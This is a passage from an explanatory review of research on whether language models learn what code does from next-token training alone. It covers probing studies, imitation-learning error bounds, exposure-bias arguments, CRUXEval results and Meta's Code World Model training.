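In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard generated all the training text themselves, which avoided the difficulty of telling what a model has learned from a corpus as mixed as The Stack. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

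The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each on five random grids. Each training example contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program, but not the grids in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter Transformer from scratch to predict the next token of this text. They then gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each. In 92.4% of cases, the program turned all five starting grids into the right final ones.

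The model learned in three phases:

- For the first half of training it mostly repeated itself, and about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it answered every request with the same program, which picked up a marker nine times.
- Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became as varied as real ones, but only 25% were correct by the end of this phase.
- In the last quarter the variety hardly changed, while the share of correct programs rose above 90%.

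The model had therefore learned what Karel programs look like well before it could reliably write one that worked.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model kept track of the robot while it wrote. They recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute at each token, and trained small classifiers called probes to read from them where the robot was, which way it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The probes' accuracy rose over the second half of training, in step with the share of correct programs.

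A probe can mislead, because it is itself a trained model. If the hidden states held only a list of the operations so far, the probe might learn to run the list by itself. To test this, the researchers changed what the operations mean and computed where the robot would have gone under the new rules. They then trained new probes to read these new positions from the same hidden states. A bare list would serve either set of rules equally well. The table gives the accuracy of each probe, averaged over the three facts:

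| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did better with the real rules than with altered ones, so the hidden states contained some information about Karel's actual semantics. The advantage was at most 12.4 points, much smaller than the headline accuracies, and it shrank for the most powerful probe, which can compute more of the answer itself. Swapping left and right made the least difference, as expected, because the robot's path is then mostly a mirror image of the real one. The gaps probably understate how much information the hidden states contained, since a probe could work out some of the altered positions from the real ones.

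Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represented states it had not yet reached, but the evidence is thin. Their best probe predicted the robot's situation two operations ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. For one operation ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

This model learned to use examples of inputs and outputs through next-token prediction alone, though Bender and Koller thought a developer would have to equip a model to interpret them. However, every program in the model's training text came with five correct results, and public code usually comes with far fewer.

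The programs were also very simple. They had no loops, branches or variables, so each operation changed the grid once and the model could follow the robot by making one update per operation. A real program may skip some lines or repeat others many times.

### Inside models of more realistic code

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, added variables. Their programs had lines such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, mixed with irrelevant assignments. Each program ended with a query for the value of one variable. A small Transformer trained from scratch answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly. Partway through training it had scored 56%, mostly by giving the number on the first or second line, which was often right.

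They also intervened in the model. They ran it on a second program that had a different number in place of the 8, copied hidden states from that run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. It did when they copied the states at the right places along the chain from `b` to `z`. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model used the information. However, the trained model still used its early shortcut for some programs and overrode it when the shortcut would have failed.

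Larger models trained on ordinary code also represent facts that the text does not state. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) tested whether SantaCoder and CodeLlama, two pretrained code models, represent the types of variables, such as whether a value is a whole number or a list of strings. In Python without type annotations, probes identified the type of a function's argument almost perfectly, beating a control with random labels by 85 and 84 points out of a possible 87.5. Giving the variables misleading names cut that margin to 76 points for SantaCoder and 61 for CodeLlama, so the models relied partly on names. On the same unannotated Python, probes were only slightly better than chance at identifying which of two functions would accept the argument, so the models apparently represented the type without reliably representing what followed from it.

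Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested programs with loops, branches and function calls, which Jin and Rinard's programs lacked. They used 16 pretrained models without instruction tuning and 24,300 short Python programs whose answer was always a single digit. At every layer, they tested whether a probe could read the correct answer from the hidden state. They also tested whether the model could use that answer, by moving the hidden state into a prompt without the code and running the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model they studied most closely, the answer became readable on average 10.7 layers before the model could use it. A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right at some layer by luck, but the main findings held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

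Many wrong answers came from computations that began well but were lost or never finished. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a usable correct answer and kept it to the end in 61.1% of programs with one function call, but in 2.5% of programs with three nested calls, although a probe could still find the answer about as early. In 47.5% of programs with four steps of arithmetic, the model reached a usable correct answer and then gave a different one. Restoring the earlier hidden state at a later layer corrected nearly half of such errors across the six kinds of program.

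*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models that followed a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe could recover the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would. But no probe did better than the model's own output probabilities, which often ranked the right value second, so the probes did not reveal a more reliable way of tracking the variable inside the model.

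Coding agents encode richer information about their programs. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on the internal states of two models as they fixed faults in real projects. Given one moment when the code passed its tests and one when it did not, the best probe would rank them correctly 83% of the time. Other probes predicted the outcomes of edits up to about 25 steps ahead with better-than-chance accuracy. This is weak evidence about text-only training because the agents could run tests as they worked and, as Silva and colleagues note, developers also train modern code models on execution traces and test results.

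*Thinking Machines*, a 2025 survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, is more sceptical. It argues that models only appear to track a program's state, exploiting statistical patterns instead of simulating the program, and that the appearance breaks down when code departs from familiar templates. Wu, Geiger and Millière's model is a counterexample to the first claim, because it learned a procedure for following variables from statistical patterns. The claim about unfamiliar code has better support. When Chen, Guo and colleagues wrote the same computation as a loop and as a list of separate lines, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a usable answer more often for the loop, though a Python interpreter would return the same result for both.

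Next-token training can therefore teach a model some of what programs do, and nearly all of it for small languages with plenty of examples. In the pretrained models of real code studied so far, this knowledge is partial, depends on how the code is written, and weakens as the number of execution steps grows.

### Whether text can teach what words refer to

A bolder reply to Bender and Koller is that a model can learn even reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, from text. People use language to talk about a shared world, so patterns in their language resemble patterns in that world. For example, the word "orange" appears in similar contexts to "red" and "yellow", and the colour orange looks similar to both. If the similarities among colour words have the same overall structure as the similarities among the colours we see, one can match the two structures to work out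 which word names which colour.

This works only if the patterns fit together in a single way. Suppose a learner has unlabelled symbols for the whole numbers, positive and negative, and knows every true statement about adding them. It cannot tell the symbol for 1 from the symbol for −1, because every true addition, such as 2 + 3 = 5, stays true when all the numbers change sign. If the learner also knows every true statement about multiplication, it can tell them apart, because 1 × 1 = 1 is true and −1 × −1 = −1 is false. Only one way of matching symbols to numbers then fits all the statements. More text can therefore remove an ambiguity, contrary to Bender and Koller's view that adding expressions never helps.

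The natural objection is that matching two patterns requires having both. A model trained only on text has the pattern of the colour words, but someone must still supply the colours, for instance with a camera. Defenders of the argument can accept this and still say that text provides most of what the matching requires, since the camera's images would not need labels.

The objection matters less for much of programming than for colours or coconuts. When a program prints 31375, its result is text, which a model can produce without a link to anything else. The objection matters more for a program that deletes files or drives a motor, because its effects may never be written down.

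## The argument that a learner must act and see the results

Every program output in a training corpus came from code that somebody else wrote and ran. A model can learn from these outputs what `range(1, n)` does, but next-token training never shows it what happens when its own code runs. Some researchers accept that text carries information about execution but still think this gap matters, because nothing corrects a passive learner's own mistakes.

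### Learning from experience

David Silver, a key contributor to the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the argument in its broadest form. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they write that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot go beyond them. They name coding as one of the fields where the knowledge in human data is close to running out. They propose learning from experience instead, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

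Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more while interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A compiler and a set of tests can do a similar job for code, but they are less strict than a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, because an incorrect program can still compile and pass the tests.

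Silver and Sutton also distinguish a person's judgement of an action from a reward based on the action's results. A reviewer who approves the faulty `sum_to` because it looks right has judged the code without seeing a result, such as the 3 that `sum_to(3)` returns. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their warning that an agent without this grounding in results becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

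In September 2025 Sutton applied the argument to language models in an interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it has no goal, so nothing makes one continuation better than another. Patel objected that next-token prediction means guessing what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says.

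Patel's argument is stronger than Sutton's for program outputs in the corpus, such as the 31375 printed after `print(sum_to(250))`, because the loss does test a prediction about what happens. Part of Sutton's objection remains, because another person made the call, so the model is trained on the results of that person's code and not on the results of code it wrote itself.

Sutton also conceded that mathematics is different, because the consequences of mathematical operations can be computed, while the empirical world has to be learned. The value of `sum_to(250)` can be computed, but how a bank's payment service handles a badly formatted date has to be learned. His argument therefore applies more strongly to software that interacts with other systems than to self-contained functions.

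Patel suggested that next-token training could supply a starting point, since a model that gets some answers right can then learn from reward. Sutton thought this was the wrong place to start. Developers of coding models have used the approach Patel described, including for codex-1 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which were both trained with reward after next-token training. Their success is evidence against Sutton's view of the starting point, but it does not settle his claim that next-token training is not enough by itself.

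### Off the expert's path

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's recorded decisions, gave the argument a mathematical form. Next-token training fits their description, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and whoever wrote the file as the expert. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but when it writes, it continues its own, and after one odd choice it may have to continue text unlike anything the expert produced.

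Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) saw this happen in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* when they trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, and the controller that imitated it often got stuck against them.

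Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already bounded the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's chance of a wrong action in the situations that the expert meets, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the learner $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

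The bound contains $T^2$ because one mistake can spoil every later step. If mistakes are equally likely at each step, a first mistake at step 1 can lead to up to $T$ mistakes, one at step 2 to up to $T-1$, and so on, for an expected total of at most $\epsilon\,T(T+1)/2$. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 5. The bound gives 10 because the mistakes might all come early. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1.

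Such growth can really occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of wrong predictions is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This describes a sequence in which each mistake flips all later predictions between right and wrong. For the same 100 steps and error rate, it gives 4.7.

Mistakes do less harm when the learner can recover from them. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets itself into, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 2$, the example gives 0.2. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reach a low error rate in those situations:

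1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger helped less with recognising handwritten words, the task most like writing text because each guessed letter helps to predict the next. It raised the share of letters recognised correctly from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5%.

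In DAgger, an expert supplies the corrections. The equivalent for programming would be a developer who reads the model's half-written function and types the next line. Running tests costs far less than paying a developer to do this, but a failed test shows only that something is wrong, not what to write instead. Public code has the same weakness as the kart laps, because it records few mistakes and corrections.

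### When length does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recordings does not have to get worse with length. They studied behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's recorded decisions directly, using the same logarithmic loss as language models. Let $n$ be the number of complete recordings, $R$ the largest total reward, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can represent, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

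$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward. The number of steps does not appear. For a program that either passes its tests or fails, $R$ is 1 whether the program has ten lines or a thousand.

The proof is based on the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. If it departs in 2% of runs, it loses at most 2% of $R$, however badly it behaves afterwards, because a program can fail only once. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still true, but it adds a loss for every bad step and takes the error per step as given, while Foster and colleagues work out how much error remains after training.

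They also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no interactive method can do better than this across the board, DAgger included. That contradicts the general claim that a learner must receive corrections on its own mistakes. But the result has conditions, and a model trained on public code meets only some of them:

| Condition | A model trained on public code |
|---|---|
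| Logarithmic loss | Met |
| The same parameters at every step | Met, since a Transformer reuses its parameters for each token |
| A limit on total reward that does not grow with length | Met if the program simply passes or fails |
| A deterministic expert | Not met, since programmers write the same function in many ways |
| The learner can represent the expert's policy | Doubtful, since programmers also acted on test runs that the text leaves out |

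If the expert does not always act the same way in the same situation, the guaranteed limit on the gap between learner and expert shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If the learner cannot represent the expert's behavior, the result depends on how one measures the mismatch between them, and under one natural measure the remaining error is again multiplied by the length of the task.

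Foster and colleagues' experiments also gave mixed evidence about text. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, models trained by imitation did no worse at 500 steps than at 50. But when a small Transformer learned from another one to close nested brackets in the right order, its error grew with length. They attributed this to the task, because longer sequences needed a more complex network. Writing code is more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a longer program usually has more definitions and conditions to keep consistent.

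Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as the expert, mistakes included.

Foster and colleagues also describe a task in which acting helps a great deal. One state in the task reveals which policy the expert is following, but the expert never visits it, so the recordings don't include it. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but programmers often do something similar. They print a variable or call an unfamiliar function to see the result, then delete the line before publishing the file.

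### One wrong token in a thousand

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, popularised a simpler argument about length. If each token has a probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would complete a 1,000-token program correctly only about 37% of the time, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. For a 5,000-token program, the rate would be under 1%.

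The formula treats errors as independent, but errors in code often occur in groups. A model that is wrong about how a library works will make the same mistake at every call. If errors still average one per 1,000 tokens but come in groups of ten, a 1,000-token program contains 0.1 groups on average, and about 90% of such programs contain no errors.

The formula also assumes that no error can be corrected. In `sum_to`, a model that has just written `range(1, n)` can still make the function correct by ending it with `return total + n`. A Python file can also define the function a second time, and the later definition replaces the earlier one. A model can recover from almost any wrong token before it stops writing, so the result depends on whether it detects its errors.

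If the model catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the error rate falls to one in 10,000 tokens and the 1,000-token program is correct about 90% of the time. Without running the code, though, a model will catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Suppose half its errors are slips, of which rereading catches nine in ten, and half are false beliefs, such as thinking that `range` includes its upper end, of which rereading catches none. The program is then correct only about 58% of the time. Calling `sum_to(3)` would expose the faulty loop whether a slip or a false belief caused it.

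LeCun's formula therefore poorly predicts how models perform on long programs, but it shows how much their performance depends on correcting errors. A model can correct errors through a chain of thought or by running the code, and both are compatible with next-token prediction.

### A fault that arises in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the formula misses a deeper problem, which is that next-token training might fail to teach a model a good plan in the first place. The formula applies to a model that has learned a good plan and predicts each token well when the text so far is correct, but then slips while writing. Software that detects errors and backtracks could recover that plan.

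They demonstrated this with a puzzle in which several chains of numbered points start from one centre, like the arms of a star. The model receives the links between points in random order, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to that end. Tracing backwards from the end makes this easy, because each point has only one point before it.

During training, however, the model is given the correct path so far at every step. After the first point on the right arm, it can find each later one by looking up the next link, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The cheat doesn't work for the first point, so only predicting that point still trains the model to trace the path backwards, and the prediction doesn't improve until the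 whole procedure is right. If the model had five candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one right combination out of 3,125.

They trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a model of a different design called Mamba. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they chose an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first point, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end regardless of the goal. Changing the training task gave different results:

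| Training task | What the model sees as it predicts | Result on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | The correct path so far | No better than guessing the arm |
| The path written backwards | The correct path so far, starting from the goal | Much better, even for models trained from scratch |
| All points predicted without seeing the path | Only the links, the centre and the goal | Success on some of the easier puzzles, failure on most |

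The successful backwards version still used next-token prediction on fixed text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) reports that a similar change, copying pieces of the later path into earlier parts of the training text, let models solve longer puzzles. The models therefore failed because of how the text was arranged, and they could overcome this without acting. Trial and error alone might not have helped, because a reward for choosing the right arm carries no more information than the correct first point, which the loss already supplied. A model that first wrote out the path backwards in a chain of thought would have a much easier task.

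Seeing the results does help once the model is writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan write that no wrapper can make up for a plan the model never learned, but in this puzzle a wrapper could check whether the path reaches the goal and, if not, try another arm. With five arms, that takes at most five tries. Trying every option becomes impractical when many choices depend on each other and can only be checked at the end. Ten choices with five options each have about 9.8 million combinations.

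Programs contain similar choices. A Python file usually begins with its imports, which depend on the code below them. When a model trains on a file that imports `deque`, a double-ended queue, the import makes the later lines that use it easier to predict. The model gets much less practice at working out from the task that a queue is needed. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test code, and comments and design notes in real projects often state the plan in advance. How often this fault affects programming is therefore unknown.

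### How one bug leads to another

A model that predicts text well may continue bad code with more bad code, because a mistake is evidence about who is writing. Suppose half the programmers in a corpus are careful and make a mistake in 1% of their functions, while the other half are hurried and make one in 30%. The best estimate of the chance that the first function in a new file has a mistake is 15.5%. If it does have one, the probability that the programmer is hurried is $0.30/(0.30+0.01)$, about 97%, and the estimated chance of a mistake in the next function rises to 29%.

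This explains why the 2021 Codex models, which were trained only to predict the next token, wrote worse code when their prompts contained bugs. Rewarding a model for passing tests counteracts this tendency, because continuing the bug lowers the reward.

Models that learn by imitating human code can also reproduce human bugs that are absent from the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects with their fixes. The models had to complete code at places where developers had once made a mistake, and they were about as likely to write buggy code there as correct code. GPT-4, which had been trained further after next-token training, was right 12.3% of the time, compared with 29.9% on ordinary code. About 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the developers' originals. The models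 may have memorised these old public projects, or the same lines may mislead both people and models.

The bug in the prompt can also be one the model wrote itself. A language model processes its own output in the same way as text from a user, so after one accidental mistake it will predict more mistakes, as if the first showed that the author was in a hurry. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, although the action contains no information that is new to the model.

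The problem is worst when the people who wrote the training text had information the model lacks. Suppose the column numbers in a company's private library start at either 0 or 1. The developers found out which by running it, so when their code calls `column(1)` to get the first column, that is good evidence that numbering starts at 1. A model that has never seen the library might choose `column(1)` by chance. If it has learned from code like theirs to treat such calls as evidence, its own guess will make it confident that numbering starts at 1, and it may add a comment stating this as fact.

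In symbols, let $\theta$ be the unknown fact and $a$ the action. Reading another person's action justifies the update

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)$$

because that person may have known $\theta$. For the model's own action, the right rule is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model itself brought the action about. Its beliefs should stay as they were until the world responds. If it runs `column(0)` and gets an error, that response is real evidence, and the model should update on it.

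Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a model to treat its actions this way, provided that each action is trained to match what an expert would have done at that point in the model's own run. DAgger collects these expert actions, but an archive of finished files does not contain them. This matters less for a function like `sum_to`, because the description and the rules of Python determine what the code should do, and the author had no relevant information that the model lacks.

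## Can models predict what code does, and does this help them write it?

Researchers can check whether a model knows what programs do by giving it a program with an input and asking for the result. Bender and Koller expected a model trained only on form to fail at this, while the argument from prediction implies that a good enough model will succeed. Success would not show how well the model writes code, because someone can trace a finished program correctly and still be unable to write one.

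### Eight hundred short functions

The usual test is CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output that Python returns. In the output task, the model sees the function and the input. In the input task, it sees the function and the output, and any input that produces this output is correct. An output question has this form:

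```python
def f(prices, limit):
    cheap = []
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            cheap.append(p)
    return cheap

assert f([4, 9, 6], 6) == ??
```

The loop keeps only the prices below 6, so the answer is `[4]`. A model that treated `<` as `<=` would answer `[4, 6]`.

Early base models were bad at predicting what programs output. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before any further training. Llama 3.1 got 36.2% of the outputs right, DeepSeek-Coder 40.4% and Gemma 2 41.5%. By September 2025, Meta's Code World Model scored 94.3% when it reasoned in writing before answering, so the test can no longer distinguish strong models well. The harder test by Chen, Bucur and colleagues can still distinguish them, since GPT-5.6 Sol got only 77.0% of the longer runs right.

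The Code World Model had also trained on execution traces and on rewards for correct code. The rise from about 40% therefore doesn't measure what a model can learn from text alone, and part of the rise didn't come from training.

### Why writing out the steps helps

*CWM* reports CRUXEval scores for the same finished model answering in four ways:

| How the model answers | Outputs correct |
|---|---|
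| States the output at once | 66.6% |
| Jumps straight to the return value, in the format of a trace | 58.1% |
| Writes out the full trace first | 87.7% |
| Reasons in ordinary language first | 94.3% |

The model had the same parameters in all four cases, so whatever it had learned about Python was available each time. The cases differed in how much work it could do before answering.

The Code World Model passes each token through 64 layers. It cannot do a calculation with more than 64 dependent steps in one pass unless it combines steps, as models did for sequences of swaps. A single line of Python may take several layers. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can continue from there. The full traces averaged 497 tokens, and the reasoning in ordinary language averaged 1,164. The last token of an average full trace could therefore depend on up to 497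 × 64, or about 32,000, layers in sequence.

For `sum_to(3)`, a trace in the style of the Code World Model runs as follows. The model writes the line that is about to run and the variables that have changed since the line before:

| Step | Line about to run | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = 0` | `n` is 3 |
| 2 | `for i in range(1, n + 1):` | `total` is 0 |
| 3 | `total += i` | `i` is 1 |
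| 4 | `for i in range(1, n + 1):` | `total` is 1 |
| 5 | `total += i` | `i` is 2 |
| 6 | `for i in range(1, n + 1):` | `total` is 3 |
| 7 | `total += i` | `i` is 3 |
| 8 | `for i in range(1, n + 1):` | `total` is 6 |
| 9 | `return total` | nothing |

Each row follows from the rows above it and one line of code. To give the answer 6 immediately, the model has to work out every row in a single forward pass or find a shortcut.

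In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow debugger commands, such as stepping to the next line or jumping to the end of the function. They varied how much of a run the model had to predict at once by revealing some of the intermediate states of CRUXEval functions and having it predict the result in one jump from there. Accuracy fell as the jump covered more of the run, and it fell faster for a 1.8-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one.

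How much a model can compute in one pass also depends on its training. The larger of these models was the Code World Model, trained further on debugger traces that include many jumps. This training raised its score for jumping straight to the return value from 58.1% to 77.9% with the same 64 layers, so the original score was not a hard limit of the architecture. When a model answers immediately and is wrong, it may lack knowledge of the language, room to compute, or training in answering that way, and many early tests of output prediction could not distinguish these causes.

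A program that never stops has no complete trace, and a partial trace does not show that it will run forever. The Meta team collected 230 small Python programs, half of which always stop, and asked models which ones do. Answering that every program stops would score 50%. When the models answered directly, the Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B, a general model, scored 49%. With written reasoning, both scored about 94%. This suggests that models can draw general conclusions about a program's behaviour when they can reason in writing. However, the programs were small and self-contained, and the team warns that the result may not carry over to real software.

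### Changing the meaning of the symbols

A model could score well on ordinary Python by guessing from similar code it has seen. For example, a model that has seen many sorting functions can guess that a new one returns a sorted list without following the code. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, changed the rules of the language to distinguish this kind of guessing from following the code.

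They used a small language that resembles C. The model received its grammar, a formal rule for every operation, and a program. It had to decide whether the program would run or stop with an error, and in the second case name the rule that the program broke. The researchers started from 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, with one error apiece:

- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
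- a `break` outside any loop
- a `continue` outside any loop
- a variable that nobody had declared

One altered version of the language swaps the meanings of pairs of familiar symbols, so `+` subtracts and `*` divides. The other replaces the operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols. The researchers rewrote the programs to match, so each still does what it did before. Under the swap, the faulty line `a = (3045 / 0)` becomes `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless when read as ordinary C.

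These results are for short programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two notations the researchers tried. Random guessing scored 16% to 18%.

| Model | Normal symbols | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering at once | 90% | 75% | 32% |
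| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answering at once | 70% | 57% | 39% |

The losses under the swap seem to come from models applying the old rules out of habit. Division by zero accounts for one sixth of the programs, and it is the only one of the five errors whose symbol the swap changes. A model that kept using the old rules but made no other mistakes would lose about 17 points. The three best models lost between 18 and 27 points across both notations. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

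New symbols give a model no learned habit to rely on, yet on short programs the reasoning model did hardly any worse with them in one notation. In the other, it scored 88%, down from 98%. Marinov and colleagues conclude that models lean on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules they are given. That fits the results with swapped symbols well, but a model that scores 98% with symbols it has never seen in these roles must be applying the supplied rules. Written reasoning raised Ministral's score from 32% to 91%, so many of the failures with new symbols came from answering without reasoning first.

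Program length reduced accuracy more. The machine-generated programs had a median of 786 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones. On these longer programs, the reasoning model scored 89% with normal symbols, 58% with swapped symbols and 68% with new ones. The most common mistake on short programs was judging a faulty program valid.

The study tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its marking was strict. A model that explained an error correctly but cited the neighbouring rule got no credit. The habit is mostly useful in everyday programming, because `*` nearly always multiplies. It can cause mistakes in code that departs from convention, such as a private library where a familiar name does something unusual.

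### Where a trained simulator fails

Even a model trained extensively on code execution makes particular kinds of mistakes. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had Meta's model write out full traces and classified its errors.

On CRUXEval, 46% of the outputs are strings, but strings made up 73% of the wrong answers. To find out whether the programs with strings were simply harder, Rahmani tested nested calls such as `f(g(x))`, without loops or branches. When the values were numbers, lists, sets or other non-string types, the model got all 70 programs with five nested functions right. With strings, it got 75% right for two nested functions and 25% for five. It had handled the same string functions correctly 95.3% of the time when tested one at a time. If the errors on each function were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-function string programs right.

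Rahmani attributes the error to the tokenizer. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but the tokenizer divides `a-.-.b` in a way that never produces this token, so a model cannot find the separator by matching that token. If so, the error comes from how the text is represented, and more knowledge of Python's `rsplit` would not fix it. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Rahmani did not test a model that reads single characters.

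Other traces failed because they were too long. Running `sum_to(250)` takes 503 steps, which an interpreter finishes in far less than a second. At about 23 tokens per step, the average for CRUXEval traces, the trace would take about 11,500 tokens, more than the 8,000 that Rahmani allowed.

Rahmani also tested long runs with programs of up to 128 lines that keep reassigning five variables in a new order. The Code World Model did well on short programs, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. GPT-5 also got worse with length. The Code World Model usually updated the variables correctly, but it failed because it eventually copied the next line of the program wrongly, which made everything after that wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases, which corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy per step.

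Beck and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary functions. Their models predicted the next line reliably and made most of their mistakes on the values of variables. Rahmani's programs consist of nearly identical lines, so it is easy to lose one's place in them.

The model's training data included the results of more than 100 million traced functions, so none of these failures comes from a lack of examples showing what code does.

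### Meta's case against static code

In Jin and Rinard's robot experiment, a model's grasp of what programs do and its ability to write them improved together, but the results didn't show whether one caused the other. Meta's team built the Code World Model in the belief that learning what code does when it runs would help a model write, test and debug code. They argue that a model needs this because learning code like any other text, line by line from left to right, is not enough.

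The model has 32 billion parameters. It first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code, and then on another 5 trillion in mid-training. Execution records made up 30% of that second stage, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes. They came from two main sources:

- **Traces.** The team collected Python functions, generated inputs for them and recorded the variables before each line ran, for more than 120 million functions. They added traces of contest solutions and of the tests in real projects. They also had another model retell 75 million function traces in ordinary language, and discarded any retelling that ended in the wrong output.
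- **Agent sessions.** Other companies' and Meta's own earlier models worked as agents on 3,150 software projects, reading files, editing code and running commands. In 55% of the 3 million sessions the task was a real reported fault, and in the rest it was a bug that the team had introduced, for example by swapping two variables. They kept failed sessions too, because the aim was to teach how a computer responds.

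All of this was still next-token training. Reward training came later.

The finished model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing faults in real projects, with a single attempt each. That was a strong result for its size in 2025, but it cannot show which part of the training was responsible. For that, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters, giving each the same 6 trillion tokens of general training and then 1 trillion tokens with a different mixture. They left out reward training. The mixtures gave these results:

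| Special data in mid-training | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
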